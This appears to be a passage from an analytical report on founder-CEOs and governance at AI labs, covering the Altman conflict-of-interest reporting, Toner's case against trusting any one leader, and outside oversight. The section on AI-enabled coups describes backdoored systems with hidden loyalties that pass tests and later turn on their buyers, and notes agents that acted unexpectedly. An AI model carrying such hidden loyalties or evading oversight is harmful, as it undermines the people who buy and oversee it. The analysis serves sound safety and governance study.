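Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, studied 2,327 large American listed companies from 1992 to 2002 and found 361 that a founder had run for at least part of the period. He calculated that an investor who each July put equal sums into every company that a founder was known to lead would have earned 16.3% a year between July 1993 and December 2002, while the market as a whole returned 10.0%.

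Founder-led companies differed from others in size, how cheap their shares were and other traits that help to predict returns. After allowing for four such factors, Fahlenbrach still found an extra return of 8.3% a year, or 10.7% if the investor put more money into the larger companies. The figure fell to 4.4% when he also controlled for things like industry, company age and the chief executive's tenure and shareholding. Leaving out most technology companies lowered the 10.7% only to about 8.3%, so technology shares didn't explain all of the extra return. Founder-led companies also spent up to 22% more on research and development and up to 38% more on buildings and equipment.

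Fahlenbrach points out that the extra returns are odd, because anybody could look up which companies had founders in charge. If founders were reliably better, investors should have bid up the shares in advance, leaving no extra return. He tried several explanations, but none accounted for much of the extra return. An earlier study of 47 founder-led companies, covering 1980 to 1991, had found no overall effect. The literature as a whole is also divided. *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022), a working paper, lists at least five studies that found founders bad for performance.

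A larger problem is that founders who remain in charge are a selected group. Founders who failed early never got their companies into a sample of large listed ones. Those in Fahlenbrach's sample had been chief executive for 16 years on average, so investors and directors had passed up many chances to remove them. Founders who expect good years ahead are also more likely to stay. Of the 372 founders in the sample (some companies had two in turn), 153 were still in office at the end and 134 had handed over to a successor. Most of the others left the sample when another company bought or merged with theirs. The survivors may well be better than average, but a board can't infer from that whether to keep a founder who is doing badly.

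Fahlenbrach compared companies with themselves before and after a founder left, and found that the market valued their assets about 13% more highly under the founder. This rules out the explanation that founders merely happen to lead better companies, but founders may still leave just before their companies would have declined anyway. He also corrected statistically for selection when studying valuation and investment, but not when calculating share returns.

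Sudden deaths avoid some of these problems because nobody chooses their timing to suit the company. *Founder CEOs and innovation* (Lee, Kim and Bae, 2020) examined American listed companies whose chief executives died suddenly between 1979 and 2002. When a professional manager replaced a founder, the company's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by 43.8%. The study controlled for research spending, so smaller budgets alone don't explain the fall. Hong Kong Baptist University's summary of the work, *From the iPad and the iPhone to a… watch*, adds that many inventors left after a founder died. This is the best evidence here that founders keep talented staff. But a sudden death is much more disruptive than a planned handover, and a board with a year to prepare might lose far less.

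*How Long Should a Founder Remain CEO?* (Hendricks, Howell and Bingham, 2021) analysed share prices and financial results at more than 2,000 listed companies and found that founder-led ones did better on average. But the advantage had disappeared by three years after listing, and from then on founders reduced the value of their companies. Cremers and co-authors found a similar pattern in American data from 1980 to 2019. Companies with supervoting shares began with higher valuations than others, possibly because of their founders' vision, but tended to lose the advantage as they aged.

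These results are hard to reconcile with Fahlenbrach's, since many of his long-serving founders must have been well past their third year as heads of listed companies. This may be because he studied only large companies, where most of the weak founders had probably already gone. The averages make it hard to defend keeping a founder indefinitely, but they are weaker evidence about any particular founder. Meta, for example, passed its third anniversary as a listed company in 2015 and became far more valuable afterwards under Zuckerberg. SpaceX and Anthropic won't reach their third anniversaries until 2029, and OpenAI hasn't listed.

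### How far the results carry over to AI labs

The typical founder-led company in Fahlenbrach's sample had a market value of about $850 million, while Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering price. Labs also make much larger bets relative to their income. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A founder's habit of investing heavily could therefore do more good or harm at Anthropic than at a software company in 1995.

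A more important difference is that most of those founders could probably have lost their jobs. Half of them owned less than 7% of their companies, and only about one in seven owned more than a quarter. Some presumably had supervoting shares, but as a group they look more like Huang at Nvidia than like Musk at SpaceX or Zuckerberg at Meta. If these founders had to satisfy a board, their good results are poor evidence for protecting founders from boards. Villalonga and Amit reached a similar conclusion in *How Do Family Ownership, Control and Management Affect Firm Value?*, which studied Fortune 500 companies between 1994 and 2000. Founders added value to those companies, but less when they had supervoting shares or similar devices. They also added value as chairmen alongside a hired chief executive, which suggests that a company can sometimes keep a founder's judgement without keeping him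 as chief executive.

Anthropic could also promote one of the other six co-founders, who would know the technology and already have the staff's trust. Albergotti's choice between Amodei and a professional manager leaves out this option. Only 11 of the 372 founders in Fahlenbrach's study handed over to a co-founder, so the study provides very little evidence of how well that works.

These studies also don't measure safety, which the labs say matters most. Share prices and patents show whether a company makes money and invents things, but they would hardly reflect a decision to hold back a dangerous model, except as a loss. The research gives investors some reason to be patient with founders in the early years after a listing. The evidence for the claim that founders are safer custodians of AI is still mostly what they say and what they have so far given up.

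### What frank internal writing is worth

A board worried about leaks could keep Amodei but stop him writing so frankly to his staff. If he sent out only what the lawyers had approved, though, it would be difficult to have the "low-ego, truth-seeking" culture that Anthropic's prospectus lists among its main advantages. When he writes down why he means to take money from Qatar, an employee who knows the region can tell him he has misjudged it, and a year later everyone can compare his predictions with what happened. This matters more at a lab than at most companies because outsiders can't test unreleased models, so the staff are among the few people who can tell whether a leader's public account of the risks is honest.

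Written commitments are also awkward to drop. Mint reported that in March 2025 Amodei dismissed the law firm Skadden Arps after it settled with Trump, and told his staff that Anthropic wouldn't work with firms he felt were giving in to an attack on the rule of law. If he hired such a firm again, his staff could ask him why.

But a message to thousands of people leaves little room for discussion. An employee who thought OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable may not have wanted to say so after the chief executive had called people who believed in them gullible. A founder's prestige makes this worse, because colleagues who admire him may take his anger as the company's position. Once he expects leaks, he may also start writing partly for outsiders, and then his staff can no longer be sure they are getting his real opinion.

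If he stopped writing to staff altogether, the frank conversations would probably continue among a few senior people. They would leak less, but most of the company couldn't check them. A better rule would be to give all staff the reasons for a decision in words he could stand to see in a newspaper, and to share his opinions of the people he is negotiating with only with those who need them. Even under this rule, a cautious editor would have cut his admission that Gulf money would probably enrich dictators, which employees had good reason to want to know.

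## The case for replacing a founder or narrowing the job

A rule about internal messages can only change how a founder writes, so it doesn't help if he is bad at running a large company or if the directors can no longer believe what he tells them. People who favour replacement say that the directors' duty is to the company, and that gratitude to its founder is not a reason to keep him.

Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, makes the business case for replacing a founder. While a company is a small technical team, its founder is often the best person to lead it. Once it has a product to sell and several departments to manage, its leader needs different skills. A new chief executive may have those skills, and may also do things the founder won't, such as abandoning the original strategy or parting with the earliest employees. Wasserman's example is Lew Cirne, who had a technical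 background and founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997. He gave investors three of the five board seats, and the board then replaced him with Richard Williams, who led Wily to a $375 million sale in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could never have managed it, but he regretted losing the job and made sure to keep control of his next company.

A frontier lab's mission strengthens the argument. Its directors depend on the chief executive to tell them what unreleased models can do and how well the safeguards work. If he misleads them about a business deal, they have to wonder whether he has also left out something about the models or the safeguards.

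### Which faults justify dismissal

Dishonesty towards the board is the clearest ground for dismissal, because every milder remedy depends on the directors knowing what the chief executive is doing. For example, they can't exclude him from a decision about a company he part-owns if he has hidden the investment. Before dismissing him, they should make sure he meant to mislead them, since people also give incomplete answers out of haste. OpenAI's directors gave a version of this reason in 2023, when they said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

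A conflict of interest doesn't show that anybody has behaved badly. Rich founders often own parts of other companies, and it is usually enough for them to disclose the stake and stay out of the decision, or to sell. Musk, for example, would be on both sides of any merger between Tesla and SpaceX, but independent directors at each company could negotiate without him, and neither company would have to dismiss him. Dismissal makes sense if a founder conceals a conflict, refuses to do anything about it, or has so many conflicts that he would have to sit out half the important decisions.

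Careless speech by a founder normally calls for editing and a warning. If the founder continues after the warning and the losses are large, the board has a reason to doubt his judgement in general. Amodei's March memo is an example of careless speech. It was rude and badly timed, but no public evidence suggests that he misled Anthropic's directors.

Weak management is harder to judge, because a company may be losing ground to a better-funded rival or having bad luck. The board also has to compare the founder with someone it could hire. If the founder is good at research but poor at running a sales force, the board can give the sales force to someone else.

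### The doubts about Altman in 2026

In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that some OpenAI shareholders privately questioned whether Altman should lead the company through a stock-market listing. They had suggested Bret Taylor, the board's chair and a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as a possible successor, according to Mint's version of the report, *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line*. Taylor responded that Altman was "uniquely qualified to be leading this company", and OpenAI's largest investors also said they supported Altman. The Journal attributed the idea of replacing him to shareholders, without saying how many there were or how much of the company they owned, but Gizmodo wrote as though the board were looking for a replacement.

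One of Altman's own remarks had given the doubters some support. Asked on the Big Technology podcast in December 2025 whether he was excited to run a public company, he answered, "Zero percent." Fortune reported that he also told the podcast he liked the idea of ordinary investors sharing in the value OpenAI created. The Journal raised worries about the business too, saying that OpenAI's lead was slipping, that Altman had handed over many of his managerial duties, and that the company had rolled back projects he had championed, including the video app Sora.

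The more serious concerns were about Altman's personal finances. He acquired stakes in hundreds of start-ups while he ran the investment firm Y Combinator, but he holds no direct equity in OpenAI, which paid him $66,000 in 2024. He can therefore gain more from a deal that helps a start-up he has invested in than from one that helps only OpenAI.

Helion, a nuclear fusion company, is the main example. Altman has been a shareholder since 2014 and put in $375 million in 2021. According to the Journal's sources, he proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in a new funding round that would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its valuation in January 2025. Helion was short of cash and had missed its own deadline for producing more electricity than it used. OpenAI employees who studied the proposal doubted the technology would work. Some avoided the Slack channel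 set up to discuss it because they worried their messages might end up in court.

OpenAI refused to invest in Helion but signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion cited the agreement to other investors. By April Helion was seeking $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, nearly three times the earlier figure, so Altman still stood to gain on paper. The Journal also reported that he had asked the Japanese investment group SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank did so, which surprised some of its staff.

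In summer 2025 Altman also approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his husband had invested through what is now the couple's family office. He proposed that OpenAI buy the company or take a controlling stake, and that the two companies build data centres in space. When the Journal asked about the talks in December, people close to OpenAI said they were no longer active, but discussions about a rocket-launch agreement continued into 2026. In February Altman called the idea of data centres in space "ridiculous", which surprised some people close to the negotiations.

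Altman said he had kept out of OpenAI's decisions about Helion. He left Helion's board in March, saying it was difficult to sit on both boards as the companies began to explore working together. A third case, Merge Labs, is less clear-cut. OpenAI invested in the start-up, which Altman helped to found and which is developing ways to link brains to computers, but his spokesperson said he owned no shares in it.

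The Journal's report also drew scrutiny from officials. In May the House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry, and six Republican attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*. Both relied on the Journal's reporting, so they add little new evidence. Critics of Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, said he and other rivals were trying to turn officials against the company.

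Taylor's testimony in that lawsuit matters more. He said Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies. If so, the board had a conflict of interest to manage, but Altman had not deceived it. Taylor was defending his own company, but he was in a position to know what Altman had disclosed.

After Altman's return in 2023, a new board said it had set up an audit committee to review conflicts like these and had strengthened its policy on them. As of April 2026 it had not published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy allowed Altman to propose the Helion investment or who approved the electricity agreement.

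This evidence made a weak case for dismissing Altman but a strong one for stricter rules. Keeping him out of the decision probably helped, since OpenAI turned down the investment. But he could still suggest the deal, and the employees who studied it knew their boss wanted it. The board could bar him from proposing transactions with companies he or his family owns. It could also ask him to sell his larger stakes and grant him OpenAI shares in return, which would be closer to the usual arrangement at listed companies.

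### Brockman takes over daily operations

OpenAI changed Altman's job without removing him. In November 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, reported to Altman and spent most of his time writing code, according to *OpenAI*, The Information's chart of the company's leaders (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2025). By August 2026, Brockman was running the company day to day.

This began when Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of products, went on medical leave in April. She named four people to cover for her, and Altman wasn't one of them. The company said he was concentrating on research, fundraising and securing computing capacity (Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026)). Brockman temporarily ran her products. In May he formally took charge of product strategy, in addition to the infrastructure he already ran (The Indian Express' *OpenAI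 looks to bring ChatGPT, Codex under one product team*). Simo left for good in July, and Brockman kept the ChatGPT business (PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026)).

A reorganisation then also gave Brockman almost all of the commercial side. In August he called Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending, eight months after she had started, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner* called him effectively the day-to-day operational leader, while Altman remained chief executive and the company's most public face. Brockman's product and infrastructure units alone had nearly 1,500 staff, according to the Czech news site CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není*.

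None of these accounts describes a board decision to restrain Altman. They mention illness, resignations and a wish to concentrate on fewer products. Parekh thought the changes looked deliberate, and that OpenAI was turning from a research lab with celebrity executives into a company with one operator. He cites a Financial Times report that annualised revenue had by then grown 35% since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion. It is hard to say who deserves the credit, because a new, cheaper model had much to do with the growth.

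The arrangement mostly addresses weak management. It does much less about conflicts of interest, because Altman kept responsibility for fundraising and computing capacity. While seeking electricity and investors for OpenAI, he may well deal with Helion or with people he wants to invest in Helion. Brockman is also unlikely to restrain Altman. He answers only to Altman, and he resigned within hours of the board dismissing Altman in 2023 (Giles, 2023, *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*).

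OpenAI had already tried something similar. In March 2025 Altman announced in *Leadership updates* (2025) that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, would oversee the business and its day-to-day operations. About a year later Lightcap moved to "special projects", and he left in August 2026. A chief executive can take this authority away from a chief operating officer unless the board writes it into the job and requires its own approval for any change.

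### What the partial remedies can fix

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate chair | A chief executive who runs the meetings of the board that is meant to supervise him | The directors still get most of their information from him |
| Chief operating officer or strong president | Poor management of daily work | Conflicts of interest, and the chief executive's power to take the work back |
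| Designated spokesperson | Careless interviews and posts | Leaked internal messages, and anything he tells the board |
| Recusal | A vote on a deal that would enrich him | His freedom to propose the deal, and pressure on staff who assess it |
| Sale of outside investments | The financial motive | Loyalty to friends and former partners |

By August 2026 OpenAI had a separate chair, a strong president and a practice of recusal, but it hadn't taken Altman out of the public eye. He and Brockman were still speaking for the company together in November, when both said they had talked privately with Jensen Huang after Huang left Nvidia (Constantin (2026), in *'Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen'*).

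Anthropic would have needed someone with the standing to read Amodei's March memo in draft and tell him to wait until morning. A spokesperson would not have helped, because he wrote the memo for staff. The remedy is simple, but he would have to accept it, and a board can't easily check whether he has.

### Whether companies do better after replacing a founder

Companies in trouble replace their founders more often. Simply comparing companies that replaced their founders with companies that kept them will therefore make replacement look harmful even where it helps.

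Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied this in 11,929 venture-backed American companies founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% replaced at least one founder, and almost 40% of the replaced founders seem to have stayed at the company in another role. In a simple comparison, replacement was associated with worse results, as expected.

Ewens and Marx then looked for something that affected the chance of replacement but was unrelated to how a particular company was doing. They used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, contracts that stop people from joining a rival for a time after leaving a job. Fourteen states had made these contracts easier or harder to enforce. Where enforcement became stricter, investors had more trouble hiring experienced executives, and founders were less likely to lose their jobs. Ewens and Marx estimated the effect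 of replacement using only the differences in replacement that these legal changes could explain. This reversed the earlier result, and replacing a founder now made a stock-market listing or an attractive sale more likely, especially if the founder had held a top executive post.

The method works only if the laws affected companies mainly through the replacement of founders. The laws might also have changed how easily a start-up could hire or keep engineers, which would affect its success whoever was in charge. Even so, the study is better evidence on dismissal than the comparisons of founder-led companies with others, because it is designed to separate the effect of replacing a founder from the effect of the company already failing.

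Replacement also seemed to help more when the founder left the company altogether, which counts against keeping a founder in a smaller role. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that founders of Fortune 500 companies added value as chairmen beside a hired chief executive, though those companies were much larger and older.

Wasserman studied control more broadly, using surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups between 2005 and 2012. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. He reports that each extra point lowered a company's valuation by 17.1% to 22.0%, but his regression coefficients imply a fall of 14.6% to 18.0%. The published figures are the percentage gain from giving up a point, which is larger because it is measured from a lower valuation.

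About half of the companies answered the survey more than once, so Wasserman could compare each company with itself over time. Permanent differences between companies, such as a better original idea, can't explain the results of that comparison, which are the lower figures in each range. But changes within a company still could. A start-up that is doing well attracts investors who pay a high price and demand board seats, so success may lead founders to lose control, as well as the loss of control leading to success. Wasserman acknowledges this and says that his tests don't assume which causes the other. His study is better evidence that founders face a choice between control and growth than that firing a founder raises a company's value.

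Danish data help explain why averages can mislead. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) followed 4,172 start-ups and argued that both the worst and the best companies are more likely to replace their founders, because the founder's ability doesn't match the business. Companies that replaced their founders were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster. A board might find this encouraging if it is sure the company will survive either way, but otherwise it should take the failures seriously.

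The companies in Wasserman's sample were much smaller than the labs. The median one had 26 employees and had raised $7 million, while OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees by late 2025. *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) found that the successors leading investors brought in were disproportionately outsiders who had already run a start-up, and that performance improved a lot. A frontier lab's board has far fewer candidates with comparable experience, because many people have run a 26-person company but nobody outside the existing labs has run a frontier lab.

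### Would a successor behave any differently?

Defenders of founders object that a new chief executive would face the same pressures with less authority. They are largely right that the competitive pressures would remain. Whoever ran OpenAI would still have to raise enormous sums, buy computing power and keep up with Anthropic and Google. If those pressures lead labs to release models too early, replacing one person won't remove the cause.

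But the pressures don't explain every fault. A successor with no stake in Helion would have no private reason to want OpenAI to fund it. If the previous CEO had been dismissed for misleading the directors, the successor would also have good reason to be frank with them. The board can also change the incentives when it appoints a successor, by paying them in company shares and limiting their outside investments. Those terms are much harder to impose on a founder who has been in office for ten years.

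The worry about authority is more serious. When most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave with Altman in 2023, even Mira Murati, who had raised concerns about his management with the board, and Ilya Sutskever, who had told him he was fired, signed the letter demanding his return, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance* (Wang, 2019) found that young British companies did markedly worse after senior managers left. But those managers left because a local business-support policy gave them better opportunities elsewhere, whereas a board that dismisses a CEO can at least choose when to do it. Ewens and Marx also recognised that employees loyal to a founder might follow him out. Their estimate should include any damage from such departures, and it was still positive on average.

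A hired chief executive's lesser authority can be useful. Employees may be more willing to tell him he is wrong, and outsiders are less likely to treat an angry message from him as the whole company's settled view. But he might find it harder to hold back a profitable model when the people who built it want to release it.

Promoting another founder would avoid some of this. Brockman has the staff's respect and already runs much of OpenAI. But CzechCrunch reports that he and his wife gave $25 million to a group supporting President Trump and $50 million to Leading the Future, which backs politicians friendly to AI, and that some employees objected. Brockman also quit the last time the board dismissed Altman, so before dismissing Altman again, a board would need to know whether Brockman would take the job.

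## The case against relying on any one leader

Whether OpenAI keeps Altman, promotes Brockman or hires an outsider, one person will still make many of its most important decisions. Helen Toner, one of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, thinks that is the real problem. She now runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises American lawmakers and agencies. In November 2026, Nilay Patel of The Verge asked her on the podcast Decoder whether Altman was trustworthy. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she said her view of him was clear, but that we are in trouble if our hopes for the future depend on any one person being trustworthy. She wanted different structures, and more people with a wider range of views taking part.

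Toner still thinks character matters. When asked if she would vote to dismiss Altman again, she said "of course". Her argument also doesn't depend on the most frightening predictions about AI. She told Patel that some people who work on AI safety underestimate how well society can adapt to dangerous capabilities. Hundreds of thousands of Americans have the training to make biological weapons, she said, yet there are few attacks, partly because the materials are hard to get. The example also fits her argument about chief executives, since nobody relies on everyone with that training having good character.

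Her conclusion depends on three claims: that outsiders can't tell whether a leader is sincere, that competition changes what sincere leaders do, and that the people inside a company who could stop its leader tend to take his side.

### How well the argument holds up

OpenAI's own directors had trouble judging Altman's sincerity. Fortune (2024) reported Toner as saying that the four directors who dismissed him had concluded "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she says she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Yet Bret Taylor, who chairs the present board, has testified that Altman was forthright about his outside interests. If directors can disagree this much about Altman, the public has little hope of settling the question. Even a personal sacrifice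 can be hard to interpret. Altman took no shares in OpenAI, and he now calls that a mistake because it confused people, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026).

Outsiders can check some things, though. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* summarises the finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with roughly 80% of it coming from AI. METR could test that without knowing whether Amodei was sincere. But a lab normally decides what outsiders may see, so a dishonest leader can restrict access to whatever they most want to hide.

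Toner told NPR in September that every lab says it wants to do things the right way, but that the public has to ask whether it can trust a lab that has "a competitor breathing down their neck" (WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026)). She told SRF that after ChatGPT came out, Google and others skipped internal safety procedures to release a similar product quickly.

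Sincere worry about safety has also created much of the competition. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis, recounts that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Altman then discussed starting OpenAI as a more responsible alternative to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. In November, the podcaster Raj Shamani asked Altman why Amodei, Musk, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever had all gone their own way. Without naming anyone, Altman said that many people come to trust only themselves to build this technology because so much is at stake, which, by Mallaby's account, could also be said of Altman in 2015.

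OpenAI's behaviour in September 2026 is the best counterexample to the claim that competition always defeats good intentions. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and delayed a release, which Toner called a good decision. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position. Anthropic also gave up part of its lead when it delayed its Mythos models. Competition makes caution harder, but a lab can still choose it. OpenAI, though, stopped after its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had acted in unexpected ways, and while rival chief executives were also calling for a slower pace. It would be harder to stop over a danger that nobody had yet seen, with a rival about to catch up.

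The claim about internal checks draws on the staff revolt that brought Altman back in 2023. But OpenAI later declined to invest in Helion, even though Altman had proposed the deal. That decision didn't require anyone to choose between Altman and their job. Internal checks may work reasonably well on particular decisions and fail when the leader's position is at stake. Nvidia is a difficult case for both sides, because Huang resigned in November and then came back.

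### What the leaders say about their own power

Altman has described the danger in much the same terms as his critics. On 14 September 2026 he wrote on X that AI progress could go very badly if humans lost control of the future to AI, or if too much power ended up in too few hands. He gave a single lab with too much power as an example, and wrote that it could be "extremely dystopian" if a very powerful AI were "used by one person or company to impress their worldview onto everyone else" (ETV Bharat, *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview*, 2026). He described avoiding both dangers as a "narrow middle path" (Scribner, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, 2026).

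Amodei had said something similar on the television programme 60 Minutes in November 2025, when he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, himself included, deciding the technology's future (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). In June 2023 Altman had gone further, telling a Bloomberg conference that no one person should be trusted with AI. "The board can fire me," he said. "I think that's important." The board fired him five months later, but he was back within days.

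These statements commit the speakers to very little. In his September posts, Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, said he was excited by ideas like independent auditors, and thought the labs could start without waiting for legislation. He also wrote that competitive pressure among American companies should never justify recklessness, and that the labs should do what they could before turning to governments, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). He did not set a date for an audit or offer anyone the power to overrule him.

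The remedy he described to Shamani was several competing labs with somewhat different approaches. That would make it harder for one company to dominate, but each chief executive would keep the same power inside his own company. More rivals would also increase the pressure that Toner worries about.

On 30 November OpenAI published "People must remain in control of the future", an essay credited to Altman, Brockman and the company. The essay proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and a requirement that labs show their safeguards are good enough before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI promised to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control. As the Free Press Journal describes them, both of the essay's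 principles concern what AI can do, not who inside OpenAI may command its most capable model or who could tell Altman to stop.

If Altman means what he says about one person or company, he should accept limits on himself while OpenAI is ahead. For instance, he could let the board inspect a record of what senior executives ask unreleased models to do, under a rule he couldn't change alone.

### If nobody is left to refuse

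Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a stronger version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes this freedom to refuse as one of the things that keep a government connected to its people. If AI systems did the work and obeyed only the leader, he would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

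The same could happen inside a lab. OpenAI's employees could bring Altman back in 2023 because the company was worth little without them, and for the same reason they could one day force out a chief executive who alarmed them. They could lose this leverage if AI did most of the research, because the chief executive could then dismiss them.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several routes to a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. The leader of a lab could build a hidden loyalty into systems he sells, such as military robots that pass every test and later turn on the government that bought them. A few people at a lab or in government could keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and designing weapons. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar case in which an executive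 and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually use it for their own ends. In the extreme, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), almost all global power could end up with one country, one company or even one person.

For any of this to happen, AI would have to outperform skilled people at most of the relevant work and do what the plotters wanted. Rivals and governments would have to lack anything comparable, or notice too late. Some routes would also require armed forces to hand important jobs to machines.

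Only part of this is close to happening. METR's assessment suggests that AI already contributes a great deal to Anthropic's research, but the company still employs thousands of people. Toner told Patel that labs use AI in more and more of their research but don't simply ask a model to improve itself. She also said that the problem of getting AI to do what its user intended isn't on course to be solved. If she is right, a plotter would be relying on systems he couldn't fully control, after getting rid of the people who might have monitored them for him. That should deter a sensible plotter, but a reckless one might try anyway, and the AI could end up in charge. Several labs are now close together at the frontier, which makes a secret monopoly on the best AI less likely unless AI-driven research lets one pull away.

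The paper proposes safeguards to restore the possibility of refusal. Labs should train their models not to help with a coup, whoever asks, and should enforce rules on misuse against senior executives as well as junior staff. Whoever trains a model decides what it refuses, so outside experts should inspect it for hidden loyalties, and security should prevent anyone from altering it secretly. Labs should also share their most powerful systems with several independent groups. Governments should set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the labs more closely, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

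### Limits from outside the company

Little of this is law yet. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It protects employees who work on those risks if they report a grave danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, though not with an executive accused in a report. Directors can therefore learn of a danger without relying on the chief executive, which might have helped OpenAI's board in 2023. But most employees don't work on catastrophic risks, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's staff gained a further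 protection when the company went public, because federal law bars listed companies from punishing employees who report securities fraud.

The California act doesn't require an independent audit. Toner told SRF that hardly anybody controls the labs now. She wants them to disclose how they make decisions and which risks they see, and she wants independent auditors to test their systems and check that the companies do what they claim. Embedded evaluators would go further than a periodic audit because they would work inside the lab and could see models during development. Amodei proposed them in September and committed Anthropic to them, and Altman promised to match him, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

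On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

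| Limit | Legally binding? | Effect on a chief executive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's whistleblower rules | Yes | He can't lawfully punish risk staff for protected reports, or rely on being the board's only source |
| California's disclosure rules | Yes | He must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, but can still release the model |
| Embedded evaluators | No, they rest on the labs' promises | Outsiders see his decisions earlier, for as long as the lab lets them in |
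| White House accord | No | An auditor and a board committee examine his controls, if the company keeps its word |

An auditor's report also helps only if someone can act on it. At SpaceX and Meta, the directors who received it would owe their seats to Musk and Zuckerberg.

### Why outside control could make things worse

Outside bodies are often slow. New York's legislature passed its own law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Companies may also capture the people meant to supervise them. An auditor whom the lab chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis, and many of the people qualified to test a frontier model have worked at a lab or would like to. Toner was more hopeful about politicians. She told Patel that congressional advisers know more about AI than they get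 credit for, and that the industry's spending against candidates who wanted to regulate AI hadn't worked very well.

The hardest objection to answer is that a government with control of the labs may use it for political ends. The courts have disagreed about whether the government punished Anthropic for its criticism. But if the government could also license models or remove a lab's chief executive, it could do far more to a chief executive who criticised it. Trump, who ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic, will choose the accord's overseer. Davidson and his co-authors count heads of state among the possible plotters, and Altman warned in his September posts that a country, as well as a lab, could gain too much power. Giving the government control of the labs could therefore leave power more concentrated than it is now.

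Toner's call for more people and more perspectives is easier to defend if no single outside body gets much power. For example, an auditor could publish its findings but not impose penalties. A regulator could impose penalties, but a court would have to review them promptly. An employee could choose between several authorities when reporting a danger. This system would make it harder for officials to punish Amodei for an angry memo, but also harder for them to stop a lab quickly if its chief executive insisted on training a model they thought dangerous.

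## What executives' statements do to customers, investors and governments

An executive usually speaks because he has decided something, such as signing a contract or delaying a product, and people respond to the decision as well as to how he explains it. Speaking more carefully can therefore prevent only some of the harm. Customers might have left OpenAI over its Pentagon deal however tactfully Altman had announced it.

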